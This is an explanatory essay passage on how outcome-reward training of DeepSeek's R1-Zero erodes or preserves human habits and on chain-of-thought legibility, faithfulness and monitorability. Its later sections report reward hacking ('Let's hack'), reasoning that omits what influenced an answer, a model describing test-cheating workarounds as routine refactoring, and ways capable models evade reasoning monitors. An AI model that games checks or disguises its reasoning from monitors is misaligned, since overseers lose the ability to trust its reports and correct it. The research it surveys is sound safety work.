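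A second experiment comes close to testing a neutral prior directly. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by answering with any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. The reward didn't depend on which of these the network chose, much as R1-Zero's reward didn't depend on tone.

Many different networks could get a perfect score on this task. Reinforcement learning produced one whose choices were close to the original network's, while SFT moved the network towards whatever labels it received. The network had also learned to recognise pictures of clothing, and it lost less of that skill under reinforcement learning than under SFT.

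Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's original choices and used them for SFT. This preserved the old skill even better than reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it trains the model on its own answers, which keeps the model near its starting point. It has no separate mechanism for protecting old skills.

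In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, measured on the new task. DeepSeek has not published that figure for R1-Zero, but it expected the model to shift a lot over thousands of training steps. The mild forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues saw may therefore not extend to a run of that length.

*Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) offers further evidence that long training does damage. It reports that open reasoning models got worse at basic skills such as perceiving what is in an image, and that a KL penalty doesn't fully prevent this because the penalty covers only the text of the current task. The experiments used models that handle both pictures and text, so the results may not apply to R1-Zero, which handles only text.

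A model can even lose the ability to solve problems it is still practising. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) tracked training problems for which all of a model's sampled answers had been correct, and found that the model later got some of them wrong. GRPO allows this because every advantage is zero when all 16 answers to a question are right, which leaves the ability to solve it temporarily as unprotected as a neutral habit. Once some answers are wrong, the rewards differ again and training can repair the loss, but it does not repair a change in tone this way.

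R1-Zero's own scores fit this picture fairly well. Its MMLU score showed that its general knowledge held up, and that knowledge helps with many of the questions it practised. But it scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, against 58.6% for DeepSeek-V3-Base. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. R1-Zero's training rewarded one fixed format, so being able to follow others was at best neutral for earning reward.

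The 12-point drop is one of the few signs that R1-Zero lost something its base model had, though differences in prompting could account for some of it. The skill was easy to teach. DeepSeek made an early version of R1 by giving the same base model SFT on a small set of conversational examples, and that version scored 71.7%.

### English and Chinese

The best documented prior to wear away is the habit of keeping to one language. Most human writing does so for pages at a time, but R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single chain of thought.

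DeepSeek suggests that R1-Zero may have mixed Chinese and English because its base model was pretrained mostly on text in those two languages. That explains why R1-Zero could write in both, but not why it switched partway through a solution, since such switches were presumably much rarer in the pretraining text. The reward probably explains the switching. R1-Zero practised on questions in both languages, and a correct answer earned the same reward whatever language the working was in.

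DeepSeek describes R1-Zero's language mixing as occasional but doesn't give a rate for R1-Zero or its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero's results alone therefore can't show how much of the mixing developed during training.

An experiment on a smaller model gives a clearer answer. DeepSeek took its 7-billion-weight distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and ran about 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning with and without an extra reward for consistent language:

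*language reward = words in the target language / all words*

Under the language reward, a chain of thought with 950 English words out of 1,000 would earn 0.95 for an English question. The model's language became steadily less consistent in the run without this reward and stayed consistent throughout the run with it. Accuracy on AIME was about the same in both runs, but the run with the reward did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench.

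The habit of staying in one language began strong, weakened when no reward supported it, and lasted when one did, as the hypothesis predicts for a neutral prior. The size of the accuracy loss also fits, because suppressing language mixing should have hurt accuracy more if mixing were very helpful.

The steady decline in language consistency doesn't necessarily mean that training was selecting for mixed language. The model had learned from examples in which DeepSeek had removed the mixing, so it presumably started close to full consistency, and even random drift could only lower it from there.

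The small loss in coding is also ambiguous. Switching languages may help a little with programming, but the language reward could also have done harm in another way. Suppose all 16 answers to a question are correct, and half have a language score of 1.00 and half 0.98. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it turns this difference into advantages of +1 and −1. Without the language reward, the question would have had no effect on training. Many updates would therefore have concerned language alone, and some may have interfered with learning to program.

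### Does mixing languages help?

If mixing languages improves accuracy, then the habit of staying in one language lowers it. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested this on QwQ-32B-Preview by preventing the model from producing words in a second language. Restricting the model to Chinese output on MATH problems written in Chinese lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, a drop that is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.0017).

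On fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, the model instead did better when it could write only in Chinese. The researchers think it was stronger in Chinese on those problems and often switched languages at the wrong moments. When they trained a small classifier to decide when switching would help, accuracy improved across their datasets.

Blocking a language can also hurt performance in itself, because a model that has learned to write a certain step in English must find another way to continue, and may do it badly for lack of practice. The fall of 5.6 points may therefore overstate how much mixing would help a model trained in one language from the beginning. DeepSeek's experiment avoids this problem because the model had thousands of training steps to adapt, and in that experiment the benefit of mixing almost disappeared.

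*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested more languages. Restricting a model's reasoning to the Latin or Chinese script made it considerably more accurate on questions in other scripts. The mix of languages in the reasoning also resembled the mix in the model's internal representations. A model may thus shift towards the languages in which it processes a problem best. If so, reasoning in the language of the question would lower accuracy on a question in Arabic, for example, but make little difference on one in English. The study did not trace the mixing back to training, so it is still unknown whether reinforcement learning causes this shift.

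Language therefore doesn't fit entirely in one row of the table. For R1-Zero, which was trained only on questions in its two strongest languages, the effect of language is best described as neutral on average, slightly helpful on some kinds of problem and slightly harmful on others.

### Pronouns and prose

DeepSeek noticed that R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or used no personal pronoun when it solved a problem, while R1 more often wrote "I". "We" is a convention of mathematical writing, as in "we now square both sides", so R1-Zero probably kept it from its pretraining text. If so, this neutral prior survived 10,400 training steps. DeepSeek describes only a tendency, though, and R1-Zero's best-known passage, the "aha moment", uses "I".

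DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to use "I" in its reasoning. It wanted reasoning that users would find engaging, so human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style. A language model then used these rewrites as examples to produce many more. DeepSeek cautions that the vivid style reflects its own engineering and may lead people to trust the model more than they should. A few thousand examples were enough to change a pronoun that had stayed the same through reinforcement learning, as Morris and colleagues' account of SFT would predict.

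R1-Zero also stopped summarising its solutions for a reader, as a textbook or a teacher would. After its chain of thought, it gave only the final answer. No part of its reward depended on a summary. DeepSeek had to use another model to add summaries before R1-Zero's solutions could serve as training examples.

This affects how to read R1-Zero's low scores for general writing. On two tests, a language model judges answers to open-ended requests:

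| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 85.5 | 53.6 | 92.3 |

DeepSeek showed the judge only what came after the chain of thought, so R1-Zero would score badly if it put little there, however well it could write. The scores also don't show that training made its writing worse, because DeepSeek-V3 had been through instruction tuning and DeepSeek gives no scores on these tests for the base model. R1-Zero most likely never learned to be a good assistant, so it had little of that skill to lose.

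### Checking without words

In the Countdown experiment, Gandhi and colleagues saw a useful habit separate from the words that usually express it. Early in training, Qwen-2.5-3B stated its checks. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, an answer in that style might contain "30 + 4 − 3 + 25 = 56, which is too high". Later the model tended to try one combination after another and stop when it reached the target:

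*25 + 30 − 3 × 4 = 43*
*(30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32*

The model must still be comparing each result with 32, or it couldn't stop at the right one. The phrase "which is too high" explains the comparison to a reader, but the next attempt doesn't seem to depend on it. In this game, then, the comparison was a useful prior and survived, while the wording either made no difference or was a slight disadvantage.

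Reflective words such as "wait" became more common in R1-Zero, so it changed at least partly in the other direction. DeepSeek counted these words but not any checks the model made without them. The tasks may explain the difference. In Countdown, a single number shows whether an attempt has failed. In a long olympiad solution, writing that a step looks wrong may help the model change course, because each new token depends on the text already written. Since a phrase can be useful in one task and unnecessary in another, a habit from a 3-billion-weight model that plays one game is only weak evidence about R1-Zero.

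### Values

There is less evidence about R1-Zero's values than about its other human priors. Human text is full of views about what is good, fair or worth wanting, and a base model learns to reproduce them. Whether a model prefers freedom to friendship makes no difference to its score on a geometry problem, so training should neither reward nor penalize its values. They should mostly persist but could drift.

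The closest evidence comes from reward models, networks that companies train to score answers the way people would, usually starting from an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues examined ten reward models built from Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). They asked 54 questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every possible one-token answer.

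Reward models built from Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built from Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The original pretrained models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both families on identical data, the difference was surprisingly durable.

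This finding doesn't transfer directly to R1-Zero, which had no reward model. But it does show that base models trained on human text can have different leanings, and that these can survive further training. The training in that study was in one respect a harder test than R1-Zero's, because it used human preferences, which often concern values, while R1-Zero's rewards concerned only answers and tags. Leanings that can survive training on human preferences therefore have a good chance of surviving R1-Zero's training.

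The argument is weaker for a long run because neutral priors have more time to drift over 10,400 steps. The model's language habit was strong, and it weakened in half that time. One-word answers are also a narrow measure of values, since a model that ranks "love" first may not behave differently when someone asks for advice.

DeepSeek's safety report covers R1 and V3 but not R1-Zero. Without its external filters, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the company's own test questions, compared with 17.6% for V3. Both models had training in how to respond to users that R1-Zero never received, so these figures are weak evidence of what outcome rewards alone do to a model's values.

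Christian and colleagues' questions would be an easy place to start, since the weights of both DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero are public. A difference between the two models' answers would show that training had changed their leanings, but not whether this happened by chance or because some leanings accompanied correct answers. Repeating the training several times from the same base model could separate these explanations, because chance changes should differ between runs, while changes that training reinforces should go the same way each time.

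## What does this imply for reading a model's reasoning?

AlphaGo Zero found a corner variation that professional Go players had not known, but it could not explain the moves because no part of its training involved words. R1-Zero writes its reasoning in English and Chinese, which people can read because its base model learned both languages from human text. Reinforcement learning did not reward R1-Zero for being understandable, so how well people can follow its reasoning depends on which of the base model's language habits survived that training.

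### Finding concepts in a network without words

Researchers have used probing to look for concepts inside AlphaZero, mostly in chess. They choose a concept that people can define, such as which side has more pieces, and record the network's activations (the numbers its units compute) for many positions. They then fit a simple formula that predicts the concept from the activations. If the formula also works on new positions, the network contains that information in an accessible form.

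*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that probes could accurately predict many human concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game and was not rewarded for playing like a person. Many of these concepts became predictable at about the time AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing fastest. Some human ideas about chess are evidently ones any strong learner will find.

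Probing can find only concepts that someone has thought to look for, and it may detect information that the network doesn't use when choosing a move.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have. It used AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions, and searched the activations for patterns that might represent a concept. It kept a pattern only if another AI system could learn the concept from examples, and if a mathematical comparison of AlphaZero's games with human games suggested that the concept was new.

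These concepts had no names, so the researchers turned each one into a set of chess puzzles. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied the puzzles, with parts of AlphaZero's search provided as explanations. The researchers concluded that people can understand and apply such concepts. They also noticed that AlphaZero and the grandmasters had different aims. AlphaZero learned to judge positions assuming that both sides play perfectly, whereas a person may prefer a move that a human opponent will find awkward.

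The method covers only fairly simple patterns and explains each plan by a single concept. It also needed access to the network's activations and to some of the best players alive. Anyone who knows English and Chinese can begin studying R1-Zero by reading what it wrote.

### How DeepSeek made R1 readable

DeepSeek found R1-Zero's text hard to read in places, so it did not use that text unedited to train its next model. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes how the company turned R1-Zero's reasoning into examples for R1:

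1. DeepSeek collected thousands of varied questions and had R1-Zero answer each one several times.
2. Programs kept the answers that were correct and in a readable format, and rejected those that repeated themselves or mixed languages.
3. Annotators and a language model made the style more conversational, and people checked the model's output.
4. DeepSeek-V3 tidied the reasoning, translated it into the language of the question where necessary, and added a clean solution. Its instructions for the solution ruled out any step that was missing from the original reasoning.

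After R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek sampled new answers from the model to make a much larger set of about 600,000 reasoning examples. The output was still "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", so DeepSeek removed examples with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation. For these, it wanted the model to think in short paragraphs with a conversational tone and no technical formatting, and to begin by working out what the user needed.

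One of the resulting mathematics examples begins "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem", and soon continues with "Hmm, okay, let me break this down." DeepSeek says that its motive for engineering this style was "primarily product-driven" and that the style is not evidence of human-like intelligence. It warns about misplaced trust because readers can easily take the "Hmm" as a sign of a mind at work.

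R1 still writes its own reasoning before each answer, and every later token depends on that text. But the examples it learned from were no longer the words that had led R1-Zero to its answers. A hesitant or cheerful tone is better evidence of the annotators' instructions than of how a calculation is going.

DeepSeek also acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential "beyond the limitations of current human priors", but gives no example. If R1-Zero wrote anything like that, the pipeline was likely to remove it, because a readability filter can't distinguish useful but unfamiliar notation from confused writing. The known loss in performance from cleaning up the text is small, at least for language mixing, where DeepSeek's experiment found only a slight loss in programming.

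### The case for the rougher model

In *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), ARC Prize considered R1-Zero the more important of the two models. Its evidence was their scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. R1-Zero scored 14% and R1 scored 15.8%, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. If human examples add so little, developers could improve reasoning without paying experts to write or label it, at least wherever a program can check the answers. ARC Prize expected models to increasingly produce their own training data in this way.

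ARC Prize also reported "little to no evidence of incoherence" in R1-Zero's text on the puzzles. It concluded that SFT is unnecessary for legible reasoning in subjects where answers can be checked reliably, but necessary for reasoning across a broad range of subjects. ARC Prize was giving its impression of one kind of task and reported no legibility scores. DeepSeek's own description is less favourable, though the two accounts are compatible if R1-Zero wrote clearly most of the time. R1-Zero averaged about 11,000 tokens per puzzle, compared with 6,000 for R1.

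It has also been suggested that training like R1-Zero's can create its own "domain specific language", a notation suited to one kind of problem. The rewards would allow this, so it is possible in principle. But coherent English on grid puzzles is not evidence that it happened, because it fits at least as well with a model that kept the language it already had before this training.

### Legible is not the same as faithful

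Legibility is how well a person can follow a chain of thought, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the answer. A chain of thought can have either without the other.

Suppose a model works out 17 × 24, the earlier example, in a Chinese shorthand for "340, 68, add". If an experimenter changes the 68 to 78 and the model then answers 418, the model was using what it had written. The text is faithful in this respect, even though it is illegible to a reader who knows no Chinese.

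Suppose another model has memorised 408. It writes out the same steps in clear English, but still answers 408 when the experimenter changes the 68 in those steps. Its working is legible, but the answer didn't come from it. (The test isn't conclusive, because a model that checks its work might have corrected the altered figure without writing the correction down.) Something like this probably happened when Qwen2.5 gave correct answers to test problems after seeing only the first part of each. Any working it wrote could not have been the full source of those answers.

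Experimenters can also change the question, for example by adding that a professor favours option C, and sample many answers with and without the remark. If C becomes much more common with the remark and the reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which chains of thought omitted such influences or justified a decision after the fact.

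Outcome rewards don't directly favour either property. They reinforce text that helps the model reach a right answer, and that text may not help a reader. But a model that isn't rewarded for looking sensible has no incentive to tidy its reasoning for readers. R1-Zero had no such incentive, but R1 did, because DeepSeek chose its style.

### Inherited language as a safety asset

About 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other organisations have argued that readable reasoning gives people an unusual chance to oversee AI systems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), the paper in which they make this argument, proposes that a second, automated system should read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of harmful intent. For example, models have sometimes written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring. Monitorability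 is how well such a system can tell from the text what a model is doing.

Part of their argument depends on how the networks are built. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it in again. A long enough sequence of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, so the chain of thought works as the model's memory on hard problems.

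This would be just as true of a model that wrote in a private code. Korbak and colleagues attribute the memory's readability to a strong "natural language prior" from pretraining, which leads models to use words much as people do. This is a human prior in the sense used here, and people have good reason to want a model to keep it. A language model trained from random weights without human text might reason well and still produce a transcript as opaque as AlphaZero's activations.

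"Chain of Thought Monitorability" distinguishes tasks on which a model has to reason in writing from tasks on which it merely tends to. The argument from architecture applies only to the first group. If a model can do a task without writing anything, harmless-looking text is weak evidence that the computation was harmless. Even on hard tasks, some of the relevant reasoning may not appear in the text.

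The researchers also thought the advantage might not last. Earlier forms of reinforcement learning relied on human ratings or human-checked data, which tended to keep the text humanlike. Outcome rewards don't have this effect, so a model might drift from ordinary English as developers scale up this training. The researchers advise developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. For example, developers could go back to an earlier version if the text becomes much less readable during training.

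### Measuring legibility

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) does not measure faithfulness, because no one can yet interpret a network's computation well enough to compare it with the text. Instead, it scores two simpler properties from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the text contains every step that person would need to reach the same answer.

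The two scores are independent. A complete proof in a language the user doesn't know gets 0 for legibility but can get 4 for coverage. A clear statement that the model intends to solve the problem, with no working, gets 4 for legibility and 0 for coverage.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did the scoring. To check it, Emmons and colleagues spoiled good chains of thought by encoding them, rewriting them in an invented language or switching language every few words. Legibility scores fell from nearly 100% to 50% or less. They then scored real reasoning from five models. They chose hard questions, so that the models probably needed the text to reach an answer, and kept only correct answers, so that the scores wouldn't depend on a model's confusion over problems it couldn't solve.

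| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

R1 was the only one of the five models that sometimes switched to another language, Chinese. Its score is weak evidence of what outcome rewards alone do to a model's writing, because R1 had been through DeepSeek's clean-up and R1-Zero was not in the test. R1-Zero would also lose points for mixing languages, which earns 2 out of 4 even if a bilingual reader could follow every step.

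High scores from a language model may also overstate how legible the text is to people, since the model may understand passages that a person could not. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) instead tests how useful a strong model's reasoning is to weaker models. Across 90,000 chains of thought from 12 models, the best-performing models produced some of the least legible reasoning.

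### Zero RL at a trillion weights

The largest test of R1-Zero's approach suggests that it can produce readable reasoning, with some help. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-weight base model from the Chinese company Ant Group without human-written solutions. A language model compared the trained model's reasoning on 90 AIME problems with that of four leading Chinese models, and judged it easier to understand than each of them in most comparisons. On problems that all five models solved, the trained model's reasoning averaged 6,368 tokens, less than half the average for any of the others.

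Tang and colleagues say that straightforward zero RL had produced text that was hard to read, so they added a step that DeepSeek had not used for R1-Zero. After the first round of reinforcement learning, they took the model's shortest correct answer to each question, had the model cut anything redundant, and trained the original base model to imitate the results. They then applied more reinforcement learning. The examples came from the model's own text, but people decided that concise text was better. The good scores therefore show that zero RL is compatible with readable reasoning, but not that it produces readable reasoning on its own.

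Text that no reward depends on can become garbled, as happened in an experiment on a smaller model with 104 billion weights. When the format reward required only a pair of thinking tags, the model learned to add endless garbled text after its answer. This stopped once the reward also required a properly closed answer with nothing after it.

The trillion-weight model also used some very human phrases. It wrote that it "might have a brain fart", called one of its own ideas "genius", and on a confusingly worded question decided to "wing it and go with 2". Tang and colleagues suspect that such phrases come from internet forums in the pretraining text. Unlike R1's "Hmm", these phrases were not requested. The remark about winging it also gives readers a reason to distrust the answer.

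The length of the reasoning was a worse guide. Tang and colleagues found that the model's answers to easy questions, which it already got right on the first attempt, kept getting longer as training continued. A long chain of thought therefore often didn't mean that the problem was hard.

### Drift as the expected result

Some reasoning models have written text far stranger than R1-Zero's. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that this is an efficient private language, because an efficient language would rarely repeat a word. They think o3's style drifted because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person, which is what we would expect from a neutral prior over a long training run.

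Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a similar sample from OpenAI's GPT-5, which includes the line "Ear illusions." They then try to prove that drift is to be expected. They define a model's drift as

*drift = average over questions of KL(human ‖ model)*

where the KL divergence covers every combination of reasoning and answer. They prove that outcome rewards set no upper limit on drift, because the reasoning can move any distance from human language without lowering the reward. In SFT, the model has to match a fixed set of examples, which does impose a limit.

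This establishes what outcome rewards allow, but the researchers clearly say that it doesn't show what those rewards cause. A stronger theorem states that any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can earn. If that theorem applied to the wording of the reasoning, keeping the text readable would always limit the model's reward.

The definition makes this theorem less alarming than it sounds. KL in this direction is large when a model almost never writes something that people often write, so a model drifts by this measure simply by becoming more reliable than people. Suppose people get a question wrong 10% of the time, always with the same answer, and a model gives that answer once in a million attempts. Even if the model's reasoning before each answer is exactly what a person would write, its drift is about 1.06. A model that writes like a person half the time and produces gibberish the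 other half has a drift of only about 0.69.

Sullivan and Koller accept that the theorem can hold through changes in the answers alone. They reply that if people usually fail at a task, humanlike reasoning that leads to correct answers must have changed its meaning. But the model could also write the sound argument that a few people would have written, which would be easy to read. They have not yet tested the theorem experimentally.

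Their experiments address a narrower idea, that strange language appears when a model has to learn something really new. They trained three small base models on GSM8K's school word problems, with reinforcement learning or with SFT on written solutions, and repeated each run five times. Other language models then read part of a solution, without the question, and guessed which answer the trained model had given. In this table, a negative number means that text from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than text from SFT:

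| Base model | Read by other small models | Read by models from repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Before training, Qwen already reached the right answer to about 61% of the questions, but it often kept writing after giving it. Much of its improvement came from learning to stop there. Llama and Gemma started at 8% and 3%, so they had more to learn, and their text became harder to follow. The results in the last column suggest that each of their runs drifted in a different direction, as we would expect if the drift were random.

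However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of strange language. The SFT models had imitated solutions that state every step, while reinforcement learning lets a model leave out steps it doesn't need. A reader without the question would do worse whether the language was strange or steps were missing. In the researchers' own example of drift, a Llama model confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, which might just be a mistake by a weak model.

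If the idea is right, it helps explain why R1-Zero stayed as readable as it did. DeepSeek-V3-Base could already produce many of the steps that training rewarded. A model that had to go well beyond its pretraining would be more likely to develop its own ways of writing.

### What OpenAI reported in 2026

By late 2026, the clearest problem at OpenAI was that its model wrote less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports a substantial fall in monitorability compared with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests, a second model read Astra's reasoning and answered a question about what Astra had done, and OpenAI compared its judgments with the known facts. There were three kinds of test:

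- **Intervention:** OpenAI changes something in the task, such as adding a hint, and the reader has to tell whether this affected the answer.
- **Process:** The task has only a few possible solutions, and the reader has to identify the steps Astra took.
- **Outcome:** The reader has to predict a property of the result, such as whether Astra's code cheats on its tests.

Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence the reader needed. More chains were also empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of the same length, much of the gap disappeared on several tests, and on one of those tests Astra was no worse than Sol even when the chains were short.

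Two tests still showed a gap with longer texts, including a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion". OpenAI's change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification, so it was legible but unfaithful. Oddly, Astra's final answers acknowledged the change more often than Sol's had, so on this test a reader could have learned more from Astra's answers than from Sol's.

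On a set of programming tasks that can't be completed honestly, Astra often described a cheating workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, whereas Sol had more openly called it a way around the rules. OpenAI finds this consistent with motivated reasoning but doesn't regard it as proof that Astra was hiding anything. A legibility score would probably miss such a description, because each word in it keeps its usual meaning.

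Astra could also do much more without written reasoning, including tasks that required an immediate numerical answer. The UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the tasks it could manage this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long people need to do them. This weakens the architectural argument for monitoring. A long enough chain of steps still has to pass through the text, but a more capable network can do more steps before it needs to write anything down.

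OpenAI compared two finished models that differed in many ways, so these results don't show that longer reinforcement learning made the text stranger. OpenAI found mostly missing text and some euphemism, and bizarre wording like o3's doesn't explain the decline. The system card supports the view that text is an incomplete record of the computation more than the view that outcome rewards inevitably make language unintelligible.

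### What developers do about it

One common precaution is to avoid training the reasoning directly. If a developer rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to make it look good without changing what it does. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) to clarify that it was still not training on the model's chain of thought. OpenAI is fairly confident that grading put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during Astra's training.

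Leaving the reasoning ungraded resembles R1-Zero's training more than R1's. It helps preserve any candour the reasoning has, but doesn't stop the reasoning from drifting or leaving things out. Korbak and colleagues also mention indirect pressures on the reasoning. A model uses many of the same weights for its reasoning and its answers, so training the answers to please people can change the reasoning too.

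Rewarding brevity has a cost as well. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, to reach correct answers in fewer tokens. They scored its reasoning for legibility and coverage on the 0-to-4 scale and took the geometric mean of the two:

| Test | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
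| AIME | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

They then tried to repair the damage with a reward for reasoning that is informative about the output. The model writes several chains of thought and outputs for the same question, and each pair earns

*r = (1 / length of output) · log [ P(output | its own reasoning) / average P(output | each reasoning) ]*

Suppose there are four chains of thought, and a one-token output has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.10. If the output were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because knowing which reasoning came first would not help predict the output.

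A model could exploit this reward by developing a code in which some irrelevant word always leads to a particular answer. To discourage that, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model when a given chain of thought leads to different outputs than it would have in the original model. This helps keep the words tied to the meanings they had in the original model, which had learned language largely from people.

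On GPQA-Diamond, the method recovered 56.3% of the loss after 200 steps and kept 80.2% of the token savings. On AIME, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss. Because the scores come from a language model, they are better evidence that the text became more complete than that it became more faithful. However, the researchers found that the gains correlated with faithfulness.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving monitorability "a core goal of the research program". The company is looking for training methods that encourage informative reasoning without teaching the model to disguise it, and for ways to monitor a model's activations directly. Monitoring activations would bring researchers back to the kind of work they did on AlphaZero, where they could find a human concept in the network only after deciding to look for it.
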